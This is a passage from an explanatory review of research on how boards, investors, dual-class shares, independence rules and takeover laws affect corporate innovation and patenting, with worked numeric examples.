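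According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the effect lasted for years after a company went public, even though the venture capitalists had typically sold their shares. Tian and Wang concluded that early investors shape a young company's culture.

Tian and Wang also argued that their result does not come from tolerant investors picking more promising start-ups. But their sample includes only companies successful enough to go public. Tolerant investors may have spent heavily on companies that never went public, so the survivors' patents do not show whether tolerance was worthwhile overall. An investor might also keep funding a failing company because it is reluctant to admit a mistake.

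### Patents after a buyout

In a leveraged buyout, a private-equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money and takes control of its board. Supporters say this frees managers from stock-market pressure for steady quarterly profits, while critics expect the new owners to cut research to repay the debt. *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg, 2010) examined 472 buyouts completed between 1986 and 2005. Each company had successfully applied for at least one patent between three years before the buyout and five years after it.

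Patents the companies applied for after the buyout year received an average of 2.49 citations in their first three years, 25% more than the 1.99 for patents they had applied for by then. Citations had become more common overall, so Lerner and colleagues also compared each patent with others from the same year and field. The companies' patents received about as many citations as the others before the buyouts and at least 0.76 more each afterward. The number of patents did not change consistently, so the companies did not raise their average simply by filing fewer.

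Seagate, a maker of disk drives, held more than a quarter of all the patents in the original data, so Lerner and colleagues treated it separately. In the four years before its buyout in 2000, its annual patent growth trailed that of two rivals, Maxtor and Western Digital, by an average of 35 percentage points. In the four years from 2000, it still trailed them, but by 8 points.

After buyouts, companies' patents also became concentrated in fewer fields, and the gain in citations was largest in fields where the companies were already strong. The share of citations from a company's own later patents rose from 18.7% to 22.5%. Lerner and colleagues found no decline in how fundamental the research was, but this pattern looks more like better exploitation of existing strengths than more exploration. A company that drops weak side projects and improves its main products can earn more citations without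 taking larger risks.

The effect may also depend on the kind of buyout. Most in the sample involved divisions of larger companies or firms that were already private. *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts* argued that there is strong reason to expect less innovation when a buyout takes a listed company private, because interest payments compete with research for cash. Heavily indebted companies spend less on research, but Lerner and colleagues noted that the cause is unclear, since struggling companies may both borrow more and spend less on research.

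They also had no instrument, and acknowledged that private-equity firms might choose companies whose research was about to improve. They thought this was unlikely to explain much of the gain, because most of the companies were in older industries where patents matter less, and most of the gain came two or three years after the purchase. But an investor who sees that a company is spreading its research too thinly can expect better focus to improve it, and that would also take a few years to show up in patents. To separate the investor's skill at choosing companies from its effect on them, researchers would need a natural experiment that put such directors on some companies' boards.

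## The case that boards seldom decide either way

Both earlier positions assume that boards strongly influence managers. Sceptics point out that many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere, depend on the chief executive for information and often owe their seats to the chief executive's approval. On this view, boards rarely start or stop risky projects.

### How success weakens a board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors whom the chief executive helped choose could still monitor effectively. In their model, directors learn something about the chief executive's ability from the company's early results. They can then hire a replacement, or keep the chief executive and negotiate over pay and who will fill vacant board seats. Later they may investigate further, which takes effort, and dismiss the chief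 executive if they dislike what they find. More independent boards investigate more.

A chief executive who has done well is hard to replace and so has bargaining power. Because an investigation can only endanger their job, they may use that power to ask for friendlier directors. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explained why directors concede this more readily than a pay rise. Directors start with the amount of oversight they think best, so reducing it slightly does almost no harm, while every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. A chief executive with poor results lacks this bargaining power and may be dismissed.

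This makes it hard to learn from comparisons between companies. Suppose one drug company's new product succeeds and another's fails. The first chief executive fills two vacancies with allies, while the second has to accept two sceptical outsiders. A researcher who compares the companies five years later will find that the one with the friendlier board has the better record of innovation, because its success let the chief executive choose allies. The pattern would appear even if no director at either company ever influenced a research decision.

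Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, tested the model on American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering the careers of more than 15,000 chief executives. The share of independent directors fell the longer a chief executive stayed, and fell faster after strong results. The pattern disappeared after the independence rules of 2002 and 2003, but long-serving chief executives then became more likely to chair the board.

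Not all of this looks like a fair reward for talent. Powerful chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after bad results. When one died or left because of serious illness, the company's shares performed about 3% better over the following days than when a less powerful chief executive died or left for the same reason. Investors apparently thought some powerful chief executives had stayed too long.

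### Inside eleven boardrooms

Directors describe themselves as active. Adams and colleagues cite a survey of mostly European directors, with few Americans, in which 75% said they set their company's strategy, policies or overall direction. Only 45% said their job was to oversee top management.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, read the complete minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes cover one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. On more than half of the agenda items, the directors received an update and made no decision.

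| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The item concerned supervision, such as accounts, audits, contracts or legal matters | 67% of items |
| The item concerned strategy | 1% of items |
| Directors had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Directors voted against the chief executive's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| Directors rejected part of the proposal | 1.5% of decisions |
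| Directors asked for more information or a further update | 8% of items |
| Directors took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of items |

On business matters, directors rejected all or part of a proposal only 1% of the time. At one company that had lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed during negotiations for a replacement, then chose the new partner and announced the choice as an update. The directors never voted on the choice, but they approved the legal papers two meetings later.

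The rejection rate understates the directors' influence, because a chief executive can drop or change a proposal that the board dislikes. At two companies, directors thought the proposed budget was much too high. One board made the chief executive write a new one. At the other, the chief executive said interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. In 63% of meetings, the directors voted at least partly against a proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative.

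These directors had little to gain from opposing the chief executive. They earned a fixed fee of $185 to $350 a meeting, and their reappointment didn't depend on how the company performed. Government ministers had appointed them, so gratitude for a board seat can hardly explain why they deferred to the chief executive. A likelier reason is that they depended on the chief executive for information and proposals, as directors of other companies do too. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also noted that interviews with directors of large listed companies had found similar behaviour.

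### Dissent and dismissal

Directors at the Israeli companies voted unanimously about 97% of the time. A 1998 model by the economist Vincent Warther, which Adams and colleagues describe, shows how unanimity can hide doubt. Each director has some private information about the chief executive, and one who voices a bad opinion risks losing her seat if she turns out to be in the minority. Suppose three of five directors doubt the chief executive. They could outvote the other two, but each knows only her own opinion and the first to speak risks her seat, so all five may vote in the chief executive's favour.

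Warther's model explains why dissent might be rare but does not measure how often dissenters lose their seats. It also fits the Israeli boards imperfectly, since ministers decided who stayed on them. Directors there may instead have settled their disagreements before voting.

Boards do act when a chief executive is failing. Many studies have found that poor profits or share returns make a change of chief executive more likely, and public records probably understate the board's part in these changes. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year studied. At least two of those departures could have passed for voluntary, although the board had forced them. In one, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at daily management, and stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. After many months,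 some directors told the chief executive that the board wanted a change. The chief executive found another job and left with the company's public thanks.

A power that boards seldom use can still influence which projects a company tries. If managers avoid new methods because they fear dismissal, as they can in Manso's model, the board never has to reject anything. Counting board votes cannot detect this influence, so a better test is to look at companies where nobody can dismiss the person in charge.

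### Founders whom shareholders cannot remove

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that the share of American companies going public with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the recent ones are venture-backed technology companies led by a founder. If fear of dismissal discourages risky projects, these companies should innovate more than others.

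Many founders and their investors expect that. In September 2024, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published an essay contrasting "founder mode" with "manager mode", as Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Why Paul Graham’s ‘founder mode’ became a rallying cry*. Graham drew on a talk by Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, whose advisers had told him to hire good people and leave them to do their jobs. Graham called the results "disastrous", according to Entrepreneur (2024). Chesky has argued that founders know how to rebuild a company because they built it, and that people accept major changes from them.

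The technology executive Bryan Cantrill (2024), in *Reflections on Founder Mode*, read the essay more narrowly, as a description of founders who defer too much to experts or convention. Chesky's story is also about one company, and about hired managers more than directors. Elon Musk has spoken directly about dismissal. Adams and Ferreira quote him explaining that he wanted more control of Tesla, which has only one class of shares, because he did not want to build a "robot army" there and then lose his position on the advice of firms such as Glass Lewis.

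Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) model this worry in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*. In their model, a founder's early work builds something that has little value outside the company. She also spends some of the company's cash for her own benefit, such as on perks or pet projects, and does this more over time. With one vote per share, the other shareholders will dismiss her once her early work is done, and because she expects this, she works less. Supervoting shares protect her position, so she works more.

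Suppose she keeps 30% of the shares. If shareholders can dismiss her, she gains 30 cents from each extra dollar of value. If they cannot, she eventually diverts 30% of the cash, but because the diversion builds up slowly, it takes only 15 cents of each dollar of the company's value at the outset. Her 30% share of the other 85 cents is 25.5 cents. If each cent she diverts is worth 0.8 cents to her, she gets another 12 cents, for a total of 37.5. That is 25% more than 30 cents, and in the model her effort and the company's cash flow also rise by 25%.

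The other shareholders also benefit at first, because 85% of a cash flow that is 25% larger is worth about 6% more than all of the smaller one. Once she diverts the full 30%, their shares are worth about 12% less than they would have been with one vote per share. If diversion closes 5% of the gap to its final level each year, and investors' required return is five percentage points above the company's growth rate, supervoting shares stop benefiting the other shareholders after about eight years.

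### Do the gains last?

Kim and colleagues tested the model on American companies from 1971 to 2022. They compared 186 companies that adopted supervoting shares after listing with others that kept a single class, and 224 companies that abolished supervoting shares with others that kept them. Adoption raised a company's market value by about 21 cents per dollar of assets in the first year. The gain began to shrink after five years and was essentially gone by the tenth.

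The effect on patents lasted longer. Citations to the companies' new patents rose after adoption, and the increase grew over the eleven years that Kim and colleagues followed. The increase came mostly from companies that began to produce cited patents, and much less from companies that already had them. Citations fell after companies abolished supervoting shares. Both changes occurred mainly in industries where equipment and workers are hard to use elsewhere, as the model predicts.

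Companies choose when to change their voting rules, so this is weaker evidence than a natural experiment. Companies that switched and companies that did not had similar trends in patents beforehand, which rules out some explanations. But a founder who has a promising idea may ask for more votes before any patent appears. The New York Stock Exchange did not allow supervoting shares until 1986, so Kim and colleagues also compared 22 companies that adopted such shares on other exchanges with similar companies listed in New York that could not. The adopters' market value rose by a similar amount, but this test did not cover patents.

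Other studies also link supervoting shares to innovation but differ on how long the benefit lasts. Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual‐class share structure and innovation*, compared companies with similar protection from takeovers and found more and better patents where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their ownership stake. The advantage disappeared within ten years of listing, whereas their 2018 summary of an earlier version gave a figure of about five years. An earlier paper by Kim and Michaely, which the 2026 paper replaces, found that older companies with supervoting shares became less efficient at innovation than single-class companies.

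The two studies may disagree partly because they compare different companies. Baran and colleagues studied companies from the time they listed, while Kim and colleagues based their main results on companies that changed their voting rules after listing. But Kim and colleagues also tracked companies from listing and found that patent output grew faster at those with supervoting shares, especially as they got older, so the choice of companies does not fully explain the difference.

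Whether the innovation benefit of supervoting shares fades over time matters for proposals to make the shares expire after a set number of years. Expiry does little harm if the benefit fades, but if it lasts, a founder who knows her control will end may invest less from the start, which is the danger Kim and colleagues stress.

Baran and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on insiders being innovative themselves, and was concentrated in companies short of money and in highly competitive industries. Cao, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, found gains in high-tech sectors and at companies facing a greater threat of takeover. These results suggest that protecting a founder helps when the founder has good ideas and outsiders might otherwise interfere. They give little reason to expect the same benefit from protecting an ordinary manager.

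It is also unclear how much boards contribute to any link between supervoting shares and innovation. Adams and Ferreira found that companies with supervoting shares have more founders on their boards, but that the boards are otherwise much like those of other companies. If boards elsewhere often removed chief executives whom supervoting shares would have protected, chief executives should stay longer at companies with these shares, but Adams and Ferreira found no evidence of this. If supervoting shares do cause more innovation, the reason may be that founders feel safer, even though boards would rarely have dismissed them.

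## What independent and closely monitoring boards do to research

If boards seldom influence what a company does, replacing some directors should have little effect on its research. A rule change in the early 2000s came close to testing this. American stock exchanges began requiring listed companies to fill most of their board seats with independent directors, who are not employees and have no material business or family tie to the company.

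### A rule that changed some boards and not others

In February 2002, after several large companies had failed, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked the exchanges to review their standards for listed companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer. The New York Stock Exchange filed its proposals in August and Nasdaq filed its rule on independent directors in October, and the SEC approved them in November 2003 (SEC, 2003). The new rules tightened the definition of independence, required a majority of each board to meet it, and strengthened independent directors' oversight of audits, nominations and pay. Companies generally had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first (Mondaq, 2004). Companies with staggered boards had longer.

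Companies that already had an independent majority could keep their directors, while the others had to find new directors or change the status of existing ones. The exchanges acted in response to corporate failures rather than companies' research plans, which gives researchers a way around the problem Hermalin and Weisbach described, in which successful chief executives can choose friendlier directors.

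However, the companies that had to change were not randomly selected. Those without an independent majority may have been younger or controlled by a founder, and their patents might have grown at a different rate anyway. The date of the change is also hard to pin down, because more than two years passed between the first proposal and the final deadline, and companies could act early.

Sarbanes-Oxley made many other changes in the same period, and researchers disagree about its overall effect on innovation. Gu and Zhang (2017) found that the Act raised both the number of patents and the citations per patent. Cao, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Impede Corporate Innovation?*, found that patenting by listed American companies fell significantly after the Act.

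Both findings could be right, because Gu and Zhang measured how some companies changed relative to others. Suppose patents fell by 30% at companies that already had independent majorities and by 10% at companies that had to create them. A researcher comparing the two groups would credit the new directors with a gain of 20 percentage points, although both groups were patenting less. The same caution applies to every study that uses the rules to compare companies in this way.

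### More patents, but no more breakthroughs

In *Independent boards and innovation*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) used the new rules to study 713 American companies from 1996 to 2006. Companies that moved to an independent board later produced 20% to 30% more patents, which received 40% to 60% more citations in total, while their research spending did not change.

On their own, these figures favour the defenders of oversight, since the same money seems to have produced more inventions that mattered more to other inventors. But Balsmeier and colleagues also found that the increase in citations came mainly from patents in the middle of the citation range. The numbers of uncited and very highly cited patents did not change significantly.

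An invented company shows how this can happen:

| Type of patent | Before the new directors | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never cited | 20 | 20 |
| In the middle | 75, with 8 citations each | 100, with 10 citations each |
| Very highly cited | 5, with 40 citations each | 5, with 40 citations each |
| Total patents | 100 | 125 |
| Total citations | 800 | 1,200 |

This company's patents have risen by 25% and its citations by 50%. But the share of patents that nobody cites has fallen from 20% to 16%, and the share that are hits has fallen from 5% to 4%, though more exploration should have raised both.

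After the change, companies also concentrated their patenting on technologies that they already knew and in which many others were patenting. Holmström's account of why innovation is hard to manage may explain this. An outside director has little to compare an unusual project with, but can easily compare a project in a crowded field with what rivals are doing. A manager who has to satisfy such directors may therefore prefer crowded fields. The choice of field may also have raised the citation figures, because a patent in a crowded field has more later patents that could cite it.

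Patents increased within about a year. A new research programme usually takes longer than that to produce anything patentable, so the first extra patents probably covered work already under way when the directors arrived. Companies can get more patents from existing research by filing on improvements they would previously have kept to themselves, or by dividing one invention among several applications. The companies also made more claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. All this fits the finding that research spending stayed the same.

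Shareholders may well want extra patents of this kind, because they help a company license its inventions or keep rivals from copying them. But they reflect more thorough use of the company's research, and are weak evidence of whether managers are trying riskier ideas.

The finding about breakthroughs is less certain than the one about ordinary patents. Very highly cited patents are rare by definition, so even a fairly large change in their number can be hard to distinguish from chance. Lerner and Seru's warning about the last years of patent data may also apply, since the sample ends in 2006.

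### Boards that push cautious managers

Lu and Wang (2018), in *Managerial conservatism, board independence and corporate innovation*, studied the same rules and drew a more favourable conclusion. They too found that board independence raised innovation, mainly in companies that were large, carried more debt, faced less competition or worked outside the technical industries. Lu and Wang argue that managers in such companies are especially likely to be too cautious. In a heavily indebted company, for instance, a failed project may lead to default, and the managers can then lose their jobs even if the project was worth the risk.

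They suggest that independent boards overcome this caution through pay. Companies with more independent boards paid their executives more in shares and especially in stock options. The section "How pay and the threat of dismissal change managers' risk-taking" covers whether options make managers take more risk.

The result on competition is the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues found for institutional investors. If independent directors matter most in sheltered industries, they probably push managers who would otherwise leave things as they are, which is closer to what the quiet-life argument predicts.

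*Board Independence And Corporate Investments*, an earlier paper by Lu and Wang, found that companies with more independent boards spent less on capital investment, such as buildings and equipment, and more on research. Lu and Wang argued that managers tend to overspend on capital investment and underspend on research, and that a good board corrects both. The paper reports an association, though, and Balsmeier and colleagues found no change in research spending when companies switched to independent boards.

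Both studies of the new rules found that independence raised measured innovation, but their interpretations of the increase differ. If managers started to take more risk, as Lu and Wang's account implies, some of the extra projects should have failed badly and others succeeded spectacularly. Balsmeier and colleagues did not find this pattern. It may exist among the cautious companies that Lu and Wang identified but disappear in an average across all companies. Alternatively, large companies in older industries may have had more unpatented improvements to file once someone asked for them.

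### When directors spend their time checking

A board can have an independent majority and still do little monitoring, so *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examined how directors divide their work. Three committees do most of a board's monitoring: the audit committee, which oversees the accounts; the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay; and the nominating committee, which proposes new directors. Faleye and colleagues called a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an American share index, from 1998 to 2006.

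Intensive monitoring did improve discipline. These boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, and they gave executives less excess pay, meaning pay above what is normal for the job. Managers also made less use of accounting estimates that can overstate or understate profits.

Faleye and colleagues also found that companies with monitoring-intensive boards made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. These companies spent less on research and obtained lower-quality patents. Investors valued them less relative to their assets, which suggests that the losses outweighed the gains from better discipline. All three disadvantages were greater at companies that needed more advice. Faleye and colleagues attribute the effect on research to the chief executive's need for support. A chief executive who sees the board mainly as an inspector has little reason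 to expect patience if an experiment fails, and so chooses routine projects.

This explanation is close to Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive tells a strict board less and so gets worse advice. But the evidence cannot separate the two accounts, because poor advice and fear of dismissal would both reduce research.

Whether a board counts as monitoring-intensive also depends on how many independent directors it has. Suppose each of the three committees has three members. Nine independent directors can fill the nine places without anyone sitting on two committees. If there are only five and they share the work evenly, four of them must sit on two, and the board counts as monitoring-intensive. These directors may be overworked, and overwork, rather than strictness, could then explain slow acquisitions and bad advice. Directors may also take on more oversight when they are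 already worried about the business, and research may fall for the same reasons that made them worry.

Faleye and colleagues' results may be compatible with those on independent majorities. The rules changed who sat on boards, whereas this study compares what directors did once there. A company might gain from adding independent directors but lose from having them only monitor management.

### Fewer disasters and fewer triumphs

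Acquisitions are another way to test whether oversight removes only bad risks or all large risks. Goranova, Priem and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Dark Side' to Monitoring?*, examined 1,451 acquisitions and mergers by listed American companies between 1997 and 2006. They measured how much each buyer's market value changed in the three days around the announcement, beyond what the market's overall movement would predict. They counted both large gains and large losses as extreme outcomes.

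Goranova and colleagues measured board monitoring with a single score that combined several characteristics, including the board's independence, the directors' shareholdings and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the gap between a typical board and one in the top sixth, went with a gain or loss that was $158.6 million smaller. Each additional percentage point of a company's shares held by its five largest institutional investors went with a gain or loss that was $22 million smaller. When the researchers looked at gains and losses separately, closer monitoring went with smaller losses and also with smaller gains.

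Companies with certain kinds of boards might choose different deals for other reasons, so the researchers tried to isolate the board's influence. They predicted each company's board from that of another large company in the same metropolitan area and sector, reasoning that neighbours copy each other's governance but do not influence each other's deals. The result held. This reasoning is open to question because neighbours in the same sector also share a local economy, which may affect both their boards and their deals.

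Share prices at the announcement show what investors expected, and investors can be wrong. Closely monitored companies may also publish more about their plans, so their announcements contain less news and move the price less.

The new rules on independence provide a partial check. Lie and Yang (2016), in *Board Independence, Corporate Spending, and Cash Holdings*, found that companies forced to add independent directors held more cash and spent less on acquisitions. Investors responded better to the deals that these companies still made. This doesn't show that the boards removed only bad deals, because the average can improve even if the best deals disappear too. Suppose a company would have made four deals, worth −$500 million, −$50 million, $50 million and $400 million to its shareholders, for an average loss of $25 million. If the board's caution prevents both the worst and the best, the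 remaining two break even on average, but shareholders miss a gain of $400 million.

This trade-off may be worthwhile for acquisitions. Goranova and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers' shareholders lost 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. They give the example of the computer maker HP, which bought the software company Autonomy and later wrote off four fifths of the price.

The same caution would do more harm in research. In the earlier example of a $10 million project with a one in ten chance of success, the company can lose no more than the $10 million, and all of the value comes from the unlikely success. A board that avoids both very large losses and very large gains would save little on such projects and give up nearly all their value. Goranova and colleagues studied only acquisitions, so their findings do not show that boards treat research this way.

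### Where the directors come from

Some companies met the new listing rules' tests for director independence by replacing insiders with outsiders. Others kept the same directors and reclassified them as independent, for instance because three years had passed since a director had worked for the company. Bowen and Taillard (2025), in *Revisiting board independence mandates*, compared the two groups. Eligibility for reclassification depended largely on facts that predated the rules, so companies had little control over which group they fell into.

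Return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at companies that had to replace directors, relative to companies that could reclassify theirs. Their overheads also rose, and their workers became less productive. These companies lost former employees from their boards, and the new directors were more likely to join monitoring committees. Bowen and Taillard concluded that the former employees had contributed useful knowledge of the business, and that companies had on average struck a good balance between advice and monitoring before the rules.

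They did not study patents, but the distinction matters for studies that do. If a researcher treats both groups as having switched to independent boards, some of those switches changed only a label. The estimated average would understate the effect of new directors joining, whether that effect is positive or negative.

Directors' knowledge may matter as much as their independence. An, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Innovation*, measured six kinds of board diversity and found that companies with more diverse boards innovated more. Variety in the directors' professions mattered most. Companies with more diverse boards also developed more technology in fields that were new to them, and they had more of the most-cited patents and more patents that were never cited. Balsmeier and colleagues looked for this pattern of exploration after companies moved to independent boards and did not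 find it.

The benefit was larger at companies with complex operations and experienced boards, so An and colleagues believe that diverse boards give better advice. If a drug company is considering an unfamiliar treatment, a biologist, a hospital manager and an insurance executive on its board are likely to notice different problems. Causation may also run the other way. A company that has already decided to enter a new field has reason to recruit a director who knows it. Researchers would then see a diverse board followed by patents in unfamiliar areas, even if the director had contributed nothing.

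Directors who all count as independent can also differ in their loyalty to the chief executive. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, studied directors who had joined after the current chief executive took office. Researchers call them co-opted because a chief executive usually influences who joins the board, and an earlier study found that they fill nearly half of all seats. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that grateful directors might protect a manager whose experiment fails, as Manso's model suggests they should, or might instead tolerate an idle one.

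One study of 1,709 American companies from 1996 to 2009 found that, for a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. The link was weak and depended on the method when all co-opted directors were counted, but it was robust for those who were also independent. Companies with more of these directors adjusted the chief executive's pay less in response to results and were less likely to dismiss the chief executive after bad ones. Consistent with this, Faleye and colleagues had found stricter discipline alongside less innovation.

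Hermalin and Weisbach's argument raises an obvious objection, since chief executives who have already innovated successfully can install more allies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used the new listing rules, which made some companies appoint independent directors for reasons unrelated to past success. Unless the chief executive changed at the same time, directors appointed to satisfy the rules joined under the sitting chief executive and so were co-opted too. The rules gave independent directors more say over nominations, but an insider-dominated board may still have chosen its first new members with the chief executive's approval. In all the studies that rely on these rules, some of the effects that researchers attribute to stricter oversight may therefore come from directors who were formally independent but well disposed towards the chief executive.

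### Reforms in other countries

Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) compared companies in 40 countries before and after reforms to the rules on boards and found that research spending increased. Rules requiring independent audit committees or more independent directors had a larger effect than other reforms. The increase was greatest in high-technology industries and the health sector.

This differs from the American results, in which Balsmeier and colleagues found no change in research spending and Lu and Wang found the largest gains outside the technical industries. One possible explanation is that oversight was weaker in many of the other countries before the reforms, so better boards could stop more waste and attract more outside money for research. Another is that reforms often change accounting and disclosure too, and a company that reports its spending more carefully may seem to do more research.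 The study also does not show whether the additional money went into exploration or into refining existing products.

### The amount and the kind of innovation

The evidence on how much companies innovate is mixed. Independent majorities were associated with more patents in America and more research spending abroad, while intensive monitoring was associated with less research and worse patents. The evidence on the kind of innovation is more consistent, but there is less of it. Only Balsmeier and colleagues and An and colleagues counted failures and breakthroughs separately, and their results suggest that independent directors encourage familiar work while directors from varied professions encourage new work. The study of acquisitions supports the idea that monitoring reduces extreme results, but only by analogy.

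The listing rules are also a weaker natural experiment than they appear. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, reexamined a 2010 paper by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas that used the reforms to estimate the effect of outside directors. Before the reforms, companies that had to change their boards were already on a different path from those that did not. When Atanasov and Black compared only companies that were similar beforehand, they could no longer use the reforms to predict which boards would change. They found the same problem in other papers based on these reforms. Duchin and colleagues published comments on an earlier draft in 2015.

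This criticism casts more doubt on the size of Balsmeier and colleagues' estimates than on the pattern they found. If the companies that had to change their boards were simply growing faster, they would probably have produced more patents of every kind, including more that nobody cited. Growth alone does not easily explain an increase confined to patents in the middle of the citation range. It is therefore reasonable to believe that independent directors led companies to patent more of their ordinary work, though figures such as 20% or 30% are less certain. Whether they also led to fewer breakthroughs is unknown, because breakthroughs are so rare that losing a few would hardly show in a sample of 713 companies.

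## What takeovers, activist investors and stock listing do to research

Shareholders can pressure managers without going through the board. They can sell their shares to a buyer who wants to replace the managers, or support an activist fund that campaigns for changes. Critics say this pressure makes managers favour quick results over research, while defenders say managers become complacent without it.

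### Why a threatened manager might cut research

In 1988 the economist Jeremy Stein explained how the threat of a takeover could lead even a loyal manager to neglect the long term. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, counting research that will pay off in five years. Investors see the company's low profits but not the promise of its research, so they value it at $70 million. A bidder who has studied the company offers $85 million, and the shareholders accept, losing $15 million. If the manager had cut the research, profits would have looked healthy, and the company would have been both worth $95 million and valued at that price. The cut costs shareholders $5 million, so it benefits them on average if the chance of such a bid is more than one in three. A manager who also wants to keep the job will cut research even when a bid is less likely.

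The argument depends on shareholders knowing less than the bidder. Large investors who understood the research would refuse the $85 million, which fits the finding by Aghion and colleagues that companies with more institutional ownership patent more.

Financial executives say they would make trade-offs of this kind. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, whose 2005 survey Manso cited, questioned more than 400 of them. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. To make earnings smoother, 78% would give up some value. The questions were hypothetical, and the executives did not say which research they would cut, which matters because cancelling a weak project does little harm.

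### More patents or fewer?

Laws against hostile takeovers let us test the two arguments. We would expect managers to do more research once a law protects them if Stein is right, and less if the quiet-life argument is right.

Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, compared companies incorporated in states that passed anti-takeover laws with companies incorporated elsewhere. He relied mainly on business combination laws, the merger-delaying laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan had studied. After a law passed, protected companies had fewer patents and fewer citations per patent. Most of the decline came two or more years later, roughly as one would expect if managers had started fewer projects. The decline was smaller at companies with large shareholders, pension fund owners, heavy debts or strong competitors. This also supports the quiet-life argument, because all of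 these can discipline managers when takeovers cannot.

Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, reached the opposite conclusion by studying takeover defences that companies adopt themselves, such as split boards. Shareholders sometimes vote on proposals to remove a defence. Companies where a proposal wins 51% of the votes should be similar to those where it wins 49%, but they are more likely to lose the defence. By comparing companies with such close votes, the study found that takeover defences increased innovation. The effect was stronger where outsiders found the company hard to judge, as Stein's argument predicts, and where competition was intense.

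This method applies only to companies where the vote was close. It also assumes that managers cannot influence whether a close vote passes. Managers who expect a close vote have a strong incentive to lobby large shareholders, and those who succeed may differ from those who fail.

### A U-shaped answer

Both findings could be partly right. Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Innovation: Theory and Evidence*, argued that managers innovate most when takeover pressure is either very weak or very strong. In their model, a manager chooses between a novel project, such as inventing a drug, and a routine one, such as making a generic copy. The novel project is worth more on average, but its early results vary more, and a buyer takes over the company only after bad early results. In a takeover, the manager loses the benefits of being in charge but receives a premium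 on their shares.

Suppose the novel project is worth 2 points more to the manager and being in charge is worth 20. The takeover premium is worth 5 points with the novel project and 4 with the routine one:

| Takeover pressure | Chance of takeover, novel project | Chance of takeover, routine project | Extra premium from the novel project | Extra expected loss of control | Net gain from the novel project |
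|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% | 1.1 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Strong | 60% | 55% | 0.8 | 1.0 | +1.8 |

A routine project does much to protect the manager's job only when takeover pressure is moderate. If pressure is weak, the manager has little to fear from a bad early result, and if it is strong, a takeover is likely whatever the manager does.

Sapra and colleagues counted how many kinds of takeover law each state had. In a state with none, such as Delaware at first, one additional law was associated with 8.7% fewer patents and 14.9% fewer citations a year. In a state with four, such as Indiana, one additional law was associated with 11.5% more patents and 19.1% more citations. Research spending followed the same pattern.

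States may pass takeover laws when their economies are changing in ways that also affect research. To separate the laws' effect from that of the local economy, Sapra and colleagues looked at patents from subsidiaries outside the parent company's state of incorporation, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done with factories, and still found the U-shape. However, their count of laws gives each one equal weight, although some kinds do far more than others to stop a bid.

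### What the laws changed

Studies of business combination laws usually assume that companies had little takeover protection before the laws and much more afterward. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, re-examined nine studies and found that accounting for other sources of protection substantially changed their conclusions.

One source of takeover protection was an older set of laws, which 38 states had by the early 1980s, that let state officials delay a takeover bid, sometimes repeatedly. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois version in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*, which effectively ended the others. A Massachusetts company therefore had strong protection from 1976 to 1982, less for the next seven years, and more again when the state passed a business combination law in 1989. A researcher who treats all the years before 1989 as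 unprotected may conclude that protection had the opposite of its real effect. According to a 2015 draft of Karpoff and Wittry's paper, about 90% of the companies covered by business combination laws had earlier been covered by one of the older laws.

Companies also had defences of their own, the strongest of which is the poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a bidder buys 20 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $50. If the holders of the other 80 each buy one new share for $25, the bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11%, and the value of its shares falls from $1,000 to about $778. Among companies that already had defences of their own, Karpoff and Wittry found no significant effect of business combination laws on any of the seven financial measures they tested, such as profitability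 and debt. The sample was much smaller, though, which makes real effects harder to detect.

Some companies had lobbied for the laws, so for them the laws were hardly an outside event.

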